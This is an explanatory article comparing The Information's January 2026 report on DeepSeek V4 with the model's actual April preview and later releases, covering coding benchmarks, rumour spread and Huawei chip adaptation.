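# DeepSeek V4: the January 2026 leak reports compared with the actual release

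## DeepSeek and its rivals in January 2026

DeepSeek V4 is a family of large language models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. On 9 January 2026 The Information, a subscription technology news site, cited two unnamed people as saying that DeepSeek would launch V4 in the coming weeks. They also said that V4 had done better at coding in employees' tests than Claude and GPT, the models of the US companies Anthropic and OpenAI. DeepSeek released a preview of V4 on 24 April and the official versions on 31 July and 13 August, so the January claims can now be checked against the models.

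### DeepSeek before V4

Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in Hangzhou in July 2023. He had earlier co-founded High-Flyer, the Chinese hedge fund that owns DeepSeek and funded it. In April 2026, The Information reported that DeepSeek was looking for outside money for the first time.

DeepSeek publishes open-weight models, which means anyone can download a model's weights (the billions of numbers that training adjusts) and run it on their own machines. It does not release its training data. Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to Claude and the main GPT models but do not release their weights. This difference helps in checking the January claims, because once DeepSeek has released a model, outsiders can test it themselves instead of relying on what the company's staff found beforehand.

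V4's predecessor, V3, came out on 26 December 2024. DeepSeek (2024) listed 671 billion parameters for it, of which 37 billion are active at any one time. Only some are active because V3 is a mixture of experts, a model that contains many sub-networks (the "experts") and sends each token (a unit of text, often part of a word) through only a few of them. The programmer Simon Willison, in *deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-V3-Base*, a blog post from before the official announcement, counted 256 experts, with 8 in use per token. The computation needed to produce a token depends mostly on the active parameters, so V3 takes much less computation to run than its full size suggests, although the computer still has to hold all 671 billion parameters in memory. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company's technical report on the preview, describes V4 as a mixture of experts too.

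Whether V3 beat Claude at coding already depended on the test. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) placed V3 behind Claude 3.5 Sonnet on engineering tasks, though well ahead of other open models. An early V3 scored 48.4% on a public leaderboard for Aider, a programming assistant, which according to Willison put it second, behind OpenAI's o1 and ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka recalls in *A Technical Tour of the DeepSeek Models from V3 to V3.2* that V3 was not popular right away. R1, which DeepSeek released on 20 January 2025, was popular immediately. It had the same architecture as V3 but extra training that taught it to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. DeepSeek (2025) rated it "on par with OpenAI-o1", then OpenAI's reasoning model, and released it under the MIT License, which permits commercial use. A week later, the share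 price of Nvidia, the US company whose chips most AI developers train on, fell 18% in a day, and DeepSeek's app had overtaken ChatGPT as the most downloaded free iPhone app in the United States. After that, any report about DeepSeek's next major model was going to attract news coverage.

V3's successor was slow to arrive. DeepSeek's release list for 2025 shows a new V3 in March, a new R1 in May, V3.1 in August, an experimental V3.2 in September and the final V3.2 on 1 December (DeepSeek, 2026). All of these came from further training on the V3 foundation. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (Liu, Mei, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes that model's one architectural change, which was to attention, the mechanism by which a model relates each token to the ones before it. In ordinary attention, the computation grows with the square of the text's length. V3.2 first scores every earlier token with a method that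 takes little computation, then attends only to the 2,048 with the highest scores.

That reduced the computation needed to process long texts, but V3.2's context window, the most text the model can take into account at once, stayed at 128,000 tokens. In one set of web-search tests, Liu and colleagues found that more than 20% of the cases exceeded that limit.

DeepSeek had also become more pessimistic about its own position. In its V3 announcement of December 2024, the company welcomed "the gap between open and closed models narrowing". A year later, Liu and colleagues wrote in the V3.2 paper that the gap "appears to be widening". The public notice for V3.2, which DeepSeek (2025) issued on 1 December, was more optimistic and promised "GPT-5 level performance", but the paper is more informative because it describes specific weaknesses. V3.2 had less world knowledge than the leading closed models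 because DeepSeek had used less computing power to train it. It often needed more tokens to reach the same quality of answer, and it was still worse at complex tasks. To address the lack of knowledge, the researchers planned to scale up pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. That would require a new foundation model rather than more revisions of V3.

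Outsiders had been expecting a new major model from DeepSeek for months. In June 2025 The Information reported that a shortage of Nvidia chips might hold back adoption of the "highly anticipated" R2 in China. DeepSeek's release list does not include an R2. On 10 December 2025 the same outlet, citing six people, reported that DeepSeek was developing its "next major model" on several thousand smuggled Nvidia chips of a type that the United States bars from export to China. The V4 report followed a month later, when the V3 foundation was just over a year old.

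### How the public tests measure coding

Four public benchmarks come up again and again in claims about coding:

- **SWE-bench Verified** gives a model real problem reports from open-source Python projects, which human reviewers have checked for fairness, and counts how many it fixes so that the project's tests pass.
- **LiveCodeBench** measures how often a model solves contest-style programming problems, with new problems added over time so that fewer of them turn up in training data.
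- A **Codeforces rating** expresses strength in the programming contests of the website Codeforces, on a scale like the one for chess players.
- **Terminal-Bench** counts how many practical tasks a model completes by typing commands into a computer's terminal.

Liu and colleagues reported the following results for V3.2 in its reasoning mode on these four benchmarks. All are percentages except the Codeforces rating.

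| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 (high effort) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 73.1 | 77.2 | 74.9 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 46.4 | 42.8 | 35.2 |
| LiveCodeBench | 83.3 | 64.0 | 84.5 |
| Codeforces rating | 2386 | 1480 | 2537 |

A month before the January report, DeepSeek already had a model that beat both a Claude and a GPT model on one coding benchmark and lost to both on another. Saying that V4 was better "at coding", without naming a benchmark, could therefore mean a very large advance or hardly any.

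The benchmarks also test different skills. LiveCodeBench and Codeforces test whether a model can write a self-contained program that solves a stated problem. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench test agentic coding, in which the model reads files, runs commands and edits code over many steps. Agentic coding is closer to what a working programmer wants from an assistant, but it is harder to measure cleanly because the model can open files and run commands only through a harness, the software that supplies its tools and instructions and limits its steps or tokens.

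V3.2 shows how much such choices can matter. Its 46.4 on Terminal-Bench 2.0 came from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, because V3.2's way of keeping its reasoning between steps did not work with Terminus, the benchmark's usual harness. With reasoning switched off, V3.2 scored 39.3 in Terminus and 37.1 in Claude Code. Changing the harness therefore made a difference of about two points, while switching on reasoning in Claude Code added about nine. These choices mattered less on SWE-bench Verified, where Liu and colleagues got between 72 and 74 in several harnesses, with and without reasoning. When models from different companies are tested in different harnesses, a lead of two or three points is weak evidence that one is better.

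Many models now let the user set the reasoning effort, which is how much they work through a problem before answering. V4's highest level is "Max". Extra reasoning can raise scores considerably on contest problems. Alongside V3.2, DeepSeek trained a variant called Speciale with a lighter penalty for long answers. Speciale scored 88.7 on LiveCodeBench, compared with 83.3 for V3.2, but used an average of 27,000 output tokens per problem instead of 16,000. Its Codeforces rating was 2701, compared with 2386 for V3.2, and it used 77,000 tokens instead of 42,000. Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 2708 with 22,000. A comparison that leaves out the effort setting can therefore hide a large difference in token use.

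### Which Claude and which GPT

DeepSeek's table compared V3.2 with models that were already a little old. It omits Claude Opus 4.5, which came out a week before V3.2. Trilogy AI's *[News Brief] Anthropic Releases Claude Opus 4.5* gives that model 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified, nearly eight points above V3.2, and eWeek's *Anthropic’s Claude Opus 4.5 Sets New Bar for Coding AI* describes it as the first to pass 80%.

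The lead in coding changed quickly that autumn. Willison (2025), in *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult*, saw the release of Opus 4.5 as Anthropic's attempt to retake the lead from OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and Google's Gemini 3, both less than a week old. Opus 4.5 cost $25 per million output tokens, while DeepSeek had charged $1.10 for V3 at the beginning of the year. This price difference helps explain the interest in a DeepSeek model that might match Claude.

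OpenAI responded with GPT-5.2 on 11 December, according to its *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025). The newsletter article *OpenAI’s Answer to Gemini 3* reported that GPT-5.2 at its "x-high" effort setting scored 62 and Opus 4.5 scored 60 on a coding index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, which averages three benchmarks. The best Claude and GPT models were therefore about level on that measure in early January.

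By the time of the V4 preview both companies had moved on, with at least these additions:

| Released | Model | Developer | On sale on 9 January 2026 | On sale on 24 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | Yes | Yes |
| 24 November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | Yes | Yes |
| 11 December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | Yes | Yes |
| 5 February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | No | Yes |
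| 5 February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | OpenAI | No | Yes |
| 17 February 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Anthropic | No | Yes |
| 5 March 2026 | GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | No | Yes |
| 16 April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | No | Yes |

The dates for the two 2025 Claude models match those in *Claude Opus 4.5* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 gives only the month, so the day comes from *Claude Opus 4.6*, a page on a small reference site. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Sonnet 4.6 gives the full date. Both OpenAI dates come from an encyclopedia entry, *GPT-5.2*. Opus 4.7 was released eight days before the V4 preview, according to *Anthropic Releases Claude Opus 4.7* by the developer Lavelle Hatcher, and Anthropic mentions the model in its release notes for 17 April. Hatcher adds that Anthropic had a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview,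 which it offered only to a handful of partners.

DeepSeek's employees ran their tests before 9 January, so the strongest Claude and GPT models they could have used were Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. They may have used a weaker Claude model, such as Sonnet 4.5, which V3.2 had already outscored on three of the four benchmarks above. If V4 was ahead of Opus 4.5 in January but behind Opus 4.7 in April, the employees' result could be accurate even though the released model was not the best at coding. The January models are the fair comparison for judging the leak, though a programmer choosing a tool in the last week of April would have cared about Opus 4.7.

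A model can quickly become outdated as a reference point. When Opus 4.5 was released, it ranked second of 148 models on Epoch AI's index of general capability, which combines many benchmarks. It now ranks 61st of 240.

The official versions of V4 faced yet another set of rival models. Anthropic's launch list for developers shows that Claude Opus 4.8 came out on 28 May, Claude Fable 5 on 9 June and Claude Sonnet 5 on 30 June. OpenAI's *Changelog* shows that the company was selling GPT-5.6 by 30 July, one day before the official V4-Flash came out.

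## What The Information reported

The Information published its article early on 9 January 2026, Pacific time, under the headline "DeepSeek To Release Next Flagship AI Model With Strong Coding Ability". The byline was "The Information Staff". Jing Yang, the outlet's Asia bureau chief, discussed the story on its video programme.

Only the opening of The Information's article is free to read. It cited two people with "direct knowledge of the plan" and said DeepSeek was expected to launch V4 "in the coming weeks". The same two people said that "initial tests" by employees, "based on the company's internal benchmarks", had shown V4 outperforming "existing models, such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT series" at coding.

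The rest of the article is for subscribers, but other outlets summarised it. According to one of the fullest summaries, by the Korean technology site DigitalToday, DeepSeek planned to release V4 in mid-February, around the Lunar New Year (17 February), though the schedule could change. DigitalToday also reported that V4 had made significant progress with very long coding prompts, which would help developers working on complex software. It had also become better at picking up patterns in data at every stage of training without its performance degrading. A DevOps.com article, *DeepSeek to unfurl AI model with enhanced coding capabilities in February*, matches this account on every point and adds that one of the sources expected V4's answers to be more organised.

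### Five claims to check

| Claim | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek planned to release V4 in mid-February | A release close to 17 February | A much later release, with no sign that plans had changed |
| V4 is the next flagship after V3, and coding is one of its strengths | A newly pre-trained model with coding results that stand out | Another revision of V3, or unremarkable coding results |
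| V4 beat existing Claude and GPT models at coding in employees' tests | The internal results themselves, or a released V4 that beats Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 on independent coding tests | A released V4 that trails both on most coding tests |
| V4 handles very long coding prompts much better than earlier models | Accuracy that holds up on programming tasks hundreds of thousands of tokens long | A bigger context window in which accuracy drops sharply |
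| V4 kept learning from its data throughout training without degrading | Training records that show steady improvement | Training records that show instability or lost skills |

The date is the easiest of these claims to check, but The Information was reporting a plan and warned that it might change. A late release would therefore not prove that the sources had invented the plan. The newsletter ChinaTalk later suggested in *DeepSeek V4* that a failed training run had delayed the model by months. If the run failed after 9 January, both sources could have described the schedule accurately.

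Outsiders cannot rerun DeepSeek's private coding tests, but they can compare the released V4 with its strongest January rivals, Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. DeepSeek had 15 more weeks to work on V4 before the preview, so the released model should be at least as good as the one its employees tested. If it still lost to both rivals on most tests, the employees had probably used an unusual set of tasks or compared V4 with weaker versions of Claude and GPT. A win would be weaker evidence about the leak's accuracy, because V4 might have overtaken those rivals only after January.

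The claim about training is the vaguest. "Without degradation" might mean that the training run was stable. In large runs, a model's error sometimes jumps, and engineers have to go back to an earlier saved copy. It might also mean that V4 retained what it learned early in training, which models tend to forget as they learn from later data. DevOps.com described degradation as a common problem that usually takes a lot of computing power to overcome, which fits either reading. DeepSeek has released V4's final weights but not the intermediate copies, so outsiders depend on what the company publishes about its training.

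The remark about more organised answers is too vague to test. DevOps.com took it as a sign of deeper reasoning, but a well-organised answer can still be wrong.

### What "initial", "internal" and "existing" leave open

"Initial" suggests that the employees had run only a first round of tests, probably on an unfinished model. More training usually raises scores, but developers also change a model before release to make it safer or cheaper to run, which can lower scores. People are also more likely to pass on a good early result than a disappointing one.

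An internal benchmark, a test set that a developer builds and keeps private, has an advantage over a public one because its questions are not on the internet, so rival models are unlikely to have trained on them. But DeepSeek's staff chose the tasks, and they may have used the same tests to decide how to train V4, which would favour V4 over Claude and GPT. The accounts of the article give no score, number of tasks, harness or reasoning effort, so V4's reported lead could be one point or twenty.

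The word "existing" limits the comparison to models available when the employees ran their tests. The words "such as" and "series" do not identify which versions of Claude and GPT were included.

### How other outlets changed the story

The Information itself began to drop the qualifiers. Its 12 January newsletter called V4 a model "which insiders say is great at coding". The description of Yang's video appearance mentioned V4's "superior coding capabilities" but not the tests.

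Reuters was more careful. Sharma, in *DeepSeek to launch new AI model focused on coding in February*, gave the news in one sentence and added that Reuters could not immediately verify it. A longer Reuters version, which CGTN published the next day as *DeepSeek to launch coding-focused AI model, the Information reports* (2026), narrowed the date to mid-February and changed the coding claim. The Information had written that the tests "showed" V4 outperforming its rivals, whereas Reuters wrote that they "suggested V4 could outperform" them. This changes the meaning of the claim as well as its degree of caution. If employees had already obtained a result by 9 January, the released model's performance cannot change that result. Saying that V4 "could" outperform its rivals invites readers to compare it with whichever models are on sale when it comes out.

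The Reuters headlines also made V4 sound more specialised than The Information had. The Information described a flagship model that was strong at coding, but "focused on coding" and "coding-focused" could lead readers to expect a model mainly for programming.

Some coverage dropped the warning about the schedule. Techzine's *DeepSeek to release V4 AI model with powerful coding capabilities in February* said flatly that DeepSeek "will release" V4 in mid-February. Introl's *DeepSeek V4 Targets Coding Dominance with Mid-February Launch*, a blog post from a company that installs AI hardware, gave a more exact date of "around February 17". Introl cited The Information for mid-February, but its source for the 17th was an article on the website of the phone brand Vertu.

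Introl and the blogger Edward Kiledjian, in *Next-generation AI model targets coding dominance* (2026), argued that the date fitted a pattern because DeepSeek had released R1 shortly before the previous Lunar New Year. One earlier release is weak evidence of a pattern, and DeepSeek had released V3 the day after Christmas.

In a post published the same day as the January report, Kiledjian also said that the new model used about 50 per cent less computation than before. None of the summaries of The Information's article includes that figure, which may have come from V3.2. *Rumors vs Reality for the Next Big Coding Model* (2026), a blog post by Kilo Code, which makes a programming assistant, gives the same percentage as the reported saving on long texts from sparse attention, which V3.2 already used.

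### Rumours that did not come from The Information

On 13 January, four days after the January report, DeepSeek published a paper on a technique called Engram. An ordinary language model stores facts and common phrases in the same parameters it uses to reason. Engram moves some of that fixed knowledge into a large lookup table, which can sit in a computer's ordinary memory instead of the scarce, fast memory on its AI chips. According to Introl, the researchers moved a 100-billion-parameter table into ordinary memory and slowed the model by less than 3%. A test model with Engram also found 97% of the facts hidden in long texts, compared with 84.2% for a similar model without it.

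People guessed that V4 would use Engram because The Information had reported progress with long prompts, and Engram was a DeepSeek technique that helped with long texts. The guess was soon being stated as fact. Introl wrote that V4 "integrates" Engram. Kilo Code marked the Engram rumour "TRUE" because DeepSeek had published the paper, although that doesn't prove that V4 uses the technique. When DeepSeek released the preview, it named a new form of attention as V4's structural innovation and did not mention Engram.

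Other specifications had even less support. In its post, Introl expected more than 700 billion parameters and repeated a report that the model would run on two RTX 4090s, gaming graphics cards with a combined 48 gigabytes of memory. Even at half a byte each, 700 billion parameters would need about 350 gigabytes, so most of the model would have to be stored in slower memory.

Introl also cited Techzine for the claim that "internal reports" described V4 fixing bugs that made other models hallucinate or get stuck in loops, but Techzine's article does not contain that claim.

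The rumoured coding score changed in a similar way, from a target for V4 to a result DeepSeek had supposedly measured. In its first post, Introl listed V4's score on SWE-bench Verified, a test built from real software problems, as still to be determined, and wrote that V4 would have to beat Opus 4.5's 80.9% to take the lead. In another post, *DeepSeek V4's 1-Trillion Parameter Architecture Targets Western AI Coding Dominance*, Introl raised the model's size to a trillion parameters and wrote that "internal benchmarks claim 80%+ SWE-bench performance". No account of the January report names SWE-bench as one of the employees' tests.

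An exact figure, 83.7%, appeared next, which Kilo Code traced to a deleted Reddit post and a post on X. According to BestHub's *DeepSeek V4 Benchmark Leak Fuels Talk of a New Coding King*, the figure circulated in a screenshot that placed V4 above Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Critics argued that V4's score of 99.4% in the same image on AIME, an American mathematics competition, was impossible under the scoring system. However, developers often average many attempts at AIME, and an average can be 99.4%. The image's results on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems with restricted access, are a stronger reason for doubt. BestHub reports that Jaime Sevilla, the director of Epoch AI, rejected those results and said that V4 had not been evaluated.

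The January report contained no number like the one in the fake screenshot, so the screenshot does not discredit it. Introl's first post predicted a context window of at least a million tokens and two versions of V4, and the preview had both. Neither detail appears in the accounts of The Information's article, so the report should not be credited with those predictions.

People were so keen to find V4 that they mistook an anonymous trillion-parameter model that appeared online for it. The Stack's *Mystery monster Chinese LLM finally claimed* reported that the model belonged to Xiaomi.

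### How much two unnamed people can establish

Readers had to trust that The Information's reporters knew who their two sources were and had good reason to believe them. The article said both had "direct knowledge of the plan", but its free part does not state that either had run the coding tests or seen the full results. The second source also adds little if both heard the news from the same colleague. Their word is reasonable evidence that DeepSeek had a plan and that insiders thought V4 was very good at coding, but not that the tests were fair.

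Some observers were cautious at the time. *DeepSeek stays mum on next AI model release* (2026), a 15 January South China Morning Post story carried by The Star, described widespread speculation that V4 would be late. Zhang Ruiwang, a systems architect in Beijing, told the Post that a launch around the Lunar New Year was not expected to stun the world as R1 had. Mitch Ashley of the research firm Futurum told DevOps.com that the real question was whether V4 would mean less rework and fewer handoffs for programmers, which a private benchmark score would not answer.

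Earlier leaks about DeepSeek had a poor record on dates. In February 2025, three people told Reuters that DeepSeek was speeding up the launch of R2, the successor to R1. Two of them said the company had planned to release it in early May but now wanted it out sooner. The company hoped R2 would be better at coding, according to The Japan Times' *DeepSeek rushes new AI model* (2025). Two weeks later, the Chinese outlet Sina Technology quoted a source who said R2 would launch on 17 March. *DeepSeek Dimisses R2 Rollout Next Week* (Li, 2025) reports that DeepSeek called this false the same day.

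In August a new rumour put the launch between the 15th and the 30th. Gizmochina's *DeepSeek has no plans to launch its R2 model in August* (2025) explains that the rumour was based partly on DeepSeek's own chatbot, which had suggested those dates to users. A chatbot has no special knowledge of its developer's schedule and can make up a plausible date. Someone close to the company denied the rumour within hours.

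DeepSeek never released a model called R2, but it released another model near each of the rumoured dates: a new V3 on 25 March, a new R1 on 28 May and V3.1 on 21 August. The sources may have heard about real preparations and got the model's name wrong. However, DeepSeek released a new or revised model every couple of months in 2025, so some releases were likely to fall near the rumoured dates by chance.

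Reports about R2's problems matched later events better than reports about its release date. In June 2025 The Information reported that DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, was unhappy with R2's performance and that the model had no release date, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek's R2 is reportedly delayed as US export controls create a shortage*. In August the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had failed to train R2 on chips from the Chinese company Huawei, even with Huawei's engineers on site, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues*. DeepSeek confirmed neither report, but both are consistent with the fact that R2 never came out.

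The Information's record on DeepSeek also includes a disputed story. In February 2025 it reported that the company was considering outside investment. Li notes that DeepSeek insiders, also anonymous, called this false a day later. The Information reported fundraising talks 14 months later, but this does not settle who was right in 2025, because a company can consider raising money and decide against it.

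On 23 February an unnamed US official wrongly predicted to Reuters that V4 could arrive "as soon as next week" (*China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*, 2026). The official also said that DeepSeek had trained the model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, as The Information had reported in December. On 3 April The Information correctly estimated that the release was "likely in the next few weeks", and the preview came out three weeks later.

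Given this record, a reader in January had good reason to believe that V4 existed and that DeepSeek was preparing to release it, but much less reason to trust the mid-February release date.

### DeepSeek's response

DeepSeek neither confirmed nor denied the January report. It did not respond to Reuters or DevOps.com, and it declined to comment when the South China Morning Post asked about a release during the Lunar New Year.

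DeepSeek's silence about V4 in January is very weak evidence that the reports were true, because the company does not consistently correct false ones. In March 2025, when a 17 March release date for R2 began to spread, its official account told user groups that "the release of R2 is fake news", in the translation given by Pandaily's *DeepSeek Officially Denies the Claim that 'R2 Will Be Released'* (2025). When rumors of an R2 launch spread in August 2025, DeepSeek made no public comment, and the denial reached the press through an unnamed person, as TechNode's *DeepSeek denies rumors of August launch for R2 AI model* (2025) shows.

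DeepSeek addressed leaks in general terms on 24 April, at the end of its announcement of the V4 preview. It asked readers to "rely only on our official accounts" for company news, "amid recent attention", and added: "Statements from other channels do not reflect our views." DeepSeek had issued a similar notice in February 2025, naming its accounts on WeChat, X and Xiaohongshu as the only official ones. That notice was a response to impostors and scams, according to The Standard's *Be wary of DeepSeeks fake accounts and scams says the AI startup*. The April reminder did not mention The Information or deny any of its claims, and the announcement did not describe the tests that employees had run before 9 January.

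## The release date

DeepSeek missed the reported date. It released the V4 preview on 24 April, 66 days after the Lunar New Year on 17 February, and the official versions followed in the summer. DeepSeek has not publicly explained the delay, but journalists and analysts have suggested several reasons, most of them related to chips.

### February to April

Reuters still expected V4 soon in a story that Virginia Business carried on 26 February as *DeepSeek withholds latest AI model from US chipmakers including Nvidia, sources say* (2026). BusinessWorld's version lists DeepSeek among several Chinese companies expected to release new models "this month", which had two days left. The story was mainly about chips. AI developers usually show an unreleased model to Nvidia and its US rival AMD so that it will run well on their processors. Two sources told Reuters that DeepSeek had shown V4 to neither,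 and had given Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers a head start of several weeks. If so, V4 was finished enough by February to hand to outside engineers.

A more precise report in the Financial Times, dated 28 February by Taibo's *It is reported that DeepSeek will release a V4 multimodal model* (2026), put the release in the following week. According to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 tests China’s AI ambitions against US rivals*, V4 was due before the Two Sessions, China's annual parliamentary meetings, which began on 4 March. TechNode's *DeepSeek plans V4 multimodal model release this week, sources say* (2026) notes that the newspaper's sources also expected the model to generate text, images and video.

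The January leak reports were wrong about the release date and about V4 generating images and video, but they may have been describing an old plan. The Chinese technology outlet 36Kr, in passages that ChinaTalk translated, reported that DeepSeek had put off training V4 to generate images and video because it was short of computing power and cash.

A longer context window also seems to have appeared in DeepSeek's service in February without any announcement, though the evidence is thin. Intelligibberish's *DeepSeek V4 Is the AI Industry's Biggest Tease* (2026), a mid-March post on a small website, says that a company called PixVerse had confirmed private tests of a million-token window and that DeepSeek had not acknowledged any change. The preview had a window of that size, so the tests may have involved an early V4.

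On 3 April The Information wrote that V4 was likely within a few weeks. A week later TechCentral.ie's *Waiting for DeepSeek* (2026), an article from the news agency AFP, described the model as "nowhere in sight". But forecasts were becoming more accurate. CnTechPost's *Chinese AI star DeepSeek targets late Apr for V4 model release* cites a report by the Chinese outlet Chuangzhiji that Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's chief executive, had told staff to expect a launch in late April. On 8 April DeepSeek had split its chatbot into a "Quick Mode" and an "Expert Mode", and people guessed that Expert Mode ran a light version of V4. On Sunday 19 April Yifan Zhang, a researcher at Princeton University, posted "V4, next week." on X. CnTechPost's *DeepSeek V4 launch expected this week following researcher's tweet* (2026) reports that most people in the industry took this to mean DeepSeek's model. DeepSeek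 released the preview on Friday 24 April.

DeepSeek confirmed none of these dates. The late-February forecasts that proved wrong were for dates only about a week away, so predicting too far ahead does not explain the errors. The sources more likely knew of a plan that kept changing, or were repeating the same rumour.

### Which date counts as the release

DeepSeek released V4 in stages, so the length of the delay depends on which stage counts.

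| Date in 2026 | What DeepSeek released | Days after the January report | Days after Lunar New Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 April | Preview of V4-Pro and V4-Flash | 105 | 66 |
| 31 July | Official V4-Flash | 203 | 164 |
| 13 August | Official V4-Pro | 216 | 177 |
| 10 September | V4.1-Flash, the successor | 244 | 205 |

The preview's release on 24 April is the fairest date to compare with the January reports. That day DeepSeek published the weights of both models with a technical report, and made the models available to app users and paying developers. The January sources had spoken of a launch, and the preview was a launch in the ordinary sense of the word. If DeepSeek had released it on 17 February, nobody would have called the January report wrong because the release was labelled a preview.

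There is a case for the later dates. On 29 June DeepSeek announced that the "official release" would come in mid-July, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek to launch V4 in mid-July with new peak-time API pricing* (2026), which implies that the company considered the April models unfinished. The extra work also improved the models. A Reuters story in the Deccan Chronicle, *DeepSeek Releases Official V4 Pro Model as it Steps Up Expansion* (2026), says that V4-Flash had beaten the April preview of the larger V4-Pro in several independent tests.

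But the official versions were not new models. When the official V4-Flash came out on 31 July, DeepSeek said that it had the same architecture as the preview and that all the gains came from post-training, according to Caixin's *DeepSeek Releases Official V4-Flash Model as China’s AI Race Intensifies* (2026). Post-training refines a model that has already learned from its main body of text. DeepSeek had worked this way before, releasing an experimental V3.2 in September 2025 and the final version 63 days later.

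The delay was therefore 66 days from the Lunar New Year, a little over two months. The newsletter aiproem, in *Part 2*, calls it a three-month delay, which is too long by that count. The release came 15 weeks after The Information reported that it would happen "in the coming weeks."

DeepSeek (2026) launched the official V4-Pro on 13 August. The Next Web's *DeepSeek launches V4.1-Flash and retires V4-Pro, its flagship model* reports that from 14 September, 32 days later, DeepSeek would send every V4-Pro request to the new V4.1-Flash and charge the lower Flash price. This was to last until V4.1-Pro arrived. DeepSeek gave no date for that model, and the company's release list up to mid-November does not include it. The change affects only DeepSeek's own service, so anyone who downloaded the preview's weights can still run them.

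### Adapting V4 to Huawei's chips

The most widely reported explanation is that DeepSeek spent the extra time making V4 run on chips from Huawei.

A chip needs software to run a model. DeepSeek's engineers had long written that software for Nvidia's chips, using Nvidia's programming system, CUDA. Huawei's Ascend chips use a different system called CANN. To move a model from one to the other, engineers have to rewrite the small programs that do the heaviest calculations, make them fast, and check that the model still gives the right output.

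The Information reported on 3 April that DeepSeek had spent the past few months working on V4 with Huawei and another Chinese chip designer, Cambricon. *China's DeepSeek V4 model will run on Huawei chips* (2026), a Reuters summary published by Khaleej Times, identifies the report's sources as two people close to the company. DigitalToday, also summarizing the report, adds that V4 was originally expected in February and that supporting Huawei's chips contributed to the delay.

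DeepSeek has confirmed that it did some of this work. In a mixture of experts, the sub-networks are spread over many chips, so each token's data has to travel to the chips that hold the experts it needs, and chips can sit idle while they wait for it. The technical report, *DeepSeek-V4*, describes a way around this. The engineers divided the experts into small groups so that the chips can calculate with one group while the data for the next is still on its way. They tested the method on both Nvidia and Huawei chips, and V4's ordinary workloads ran 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as with strong conventional software. This work shows that DeepSeek was preparing V4 for Huawei's chips before the release, but not that it delayed the release.

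After the preview came out, a second source made the same argument. Yuyuantantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster China Central Television, wrote that DeepSeek had spent months reworking its software for Ascend instead of putting speed first. Bloomberg reported this in a story that The Edge Singapore ran as *DeepSeek V4 delay shows shift to China chips, says CCTV account* (2026). The story cites industry analysts on the wider growth of Chinese chips, but it does not say how the account knew why V4 was late. The post deserves little weight on its own, because the Chinese government wants companies to depend less on foreign chips and this explanation presents a late product as a national achievement. The Information and Reuters had no such interest, and their reports came first.

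It is less clear why DeepSeek would have held back the whole release for Huawei. It could have published V4 for Nvidia chips in February and added Huawei support later. Ben Bajarin of the research firm Creative Strategies told Reuters that AI coding tools were cutting the time needed to make software run well on new hardware "from months to weeks". Huawei's newest chips were not going to help DeepSeek much in April anyway, because DeepSeek did not expect large systems built from them to ship in volume until the second half of the year.

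If DeepSeek did wait, it probably chose to. aiproem interprets the delay as a decision to launch later in order to help build up a Chinese chip industry. Some customers also had a reason to want V4 to support Huawei chips from the first day. The Information reported, citing five people, that Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent had ordered hundreds of thousands of Huawei's upcoming chips, partly to sell V4 through their cloud services.

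### Running V4 and training it are different

Several reports confused two separate claims, that V4 runs on Huawei chips and that DeepSeek trained it on them.

Running a finished model, or inference, takes far less computing power than training it. A company can also spread the work over separate groups of machines, each answering different users. In training, thousands of chips may have to work on one model for weeks and keep exchanging results, so slow connections or unreliable software can delay the whole run. A chip that is good enough for inference can therefore be a poor choice for training.

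In a livestream a few hours after the V4 preview came out, Huawei said its whole line of Ascend "SuperNode" systems was "fully adapted" to running the model, according to Chow and Chen in *Huawei, DeepSeek strengthen China’s AI self-reliance with collaboration on V4 model*. The claim was mostly about inference, and Chow and Chen add that the most advanced Chinese models still depend on US chips for training.

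Other accounts disagree about how DeepSeek trained V4:

- Gordon (2026), in *DeepSeek unveils its newest model at rock-bottom prices*, writes that DeepSeek said it had used Ascend chips to train V4.
- Quartz (2026) reports that Huawei acknowledged a role for its processors in the training, but that nobody outside knows how large it was.
- ChinaTalk states that DeepSeek trained V4 on Nvidia chips, though elsewhere in the same article it says only that the model "probably" relied on them.
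- The US official who told Reuters in February that DeepSeek had used Nvidia's Blackwell chips placed them in a cluster in mainland China, and predicted that DeepSeek would publicly credit Huawei's chips instead.

The text of DeepSeek's English announcement does not mention training hardware. Gordon's article does not quote the statement it attributes to DeepSeek. It later mentions DeepSeek's ability to train and run V4 on Huawei chips, but the only joint work it describes is getting the model to run on Ascend, so Gordon may have confused running the model with training it. The US official also had a stake, since Washington was debating how strictly to control chip exports. But The Information's six sources had already described smuggled Blackwell chips in December. Nvidia told The Information that it had seen no evidence of this and that such smuggling "seems farfetched".

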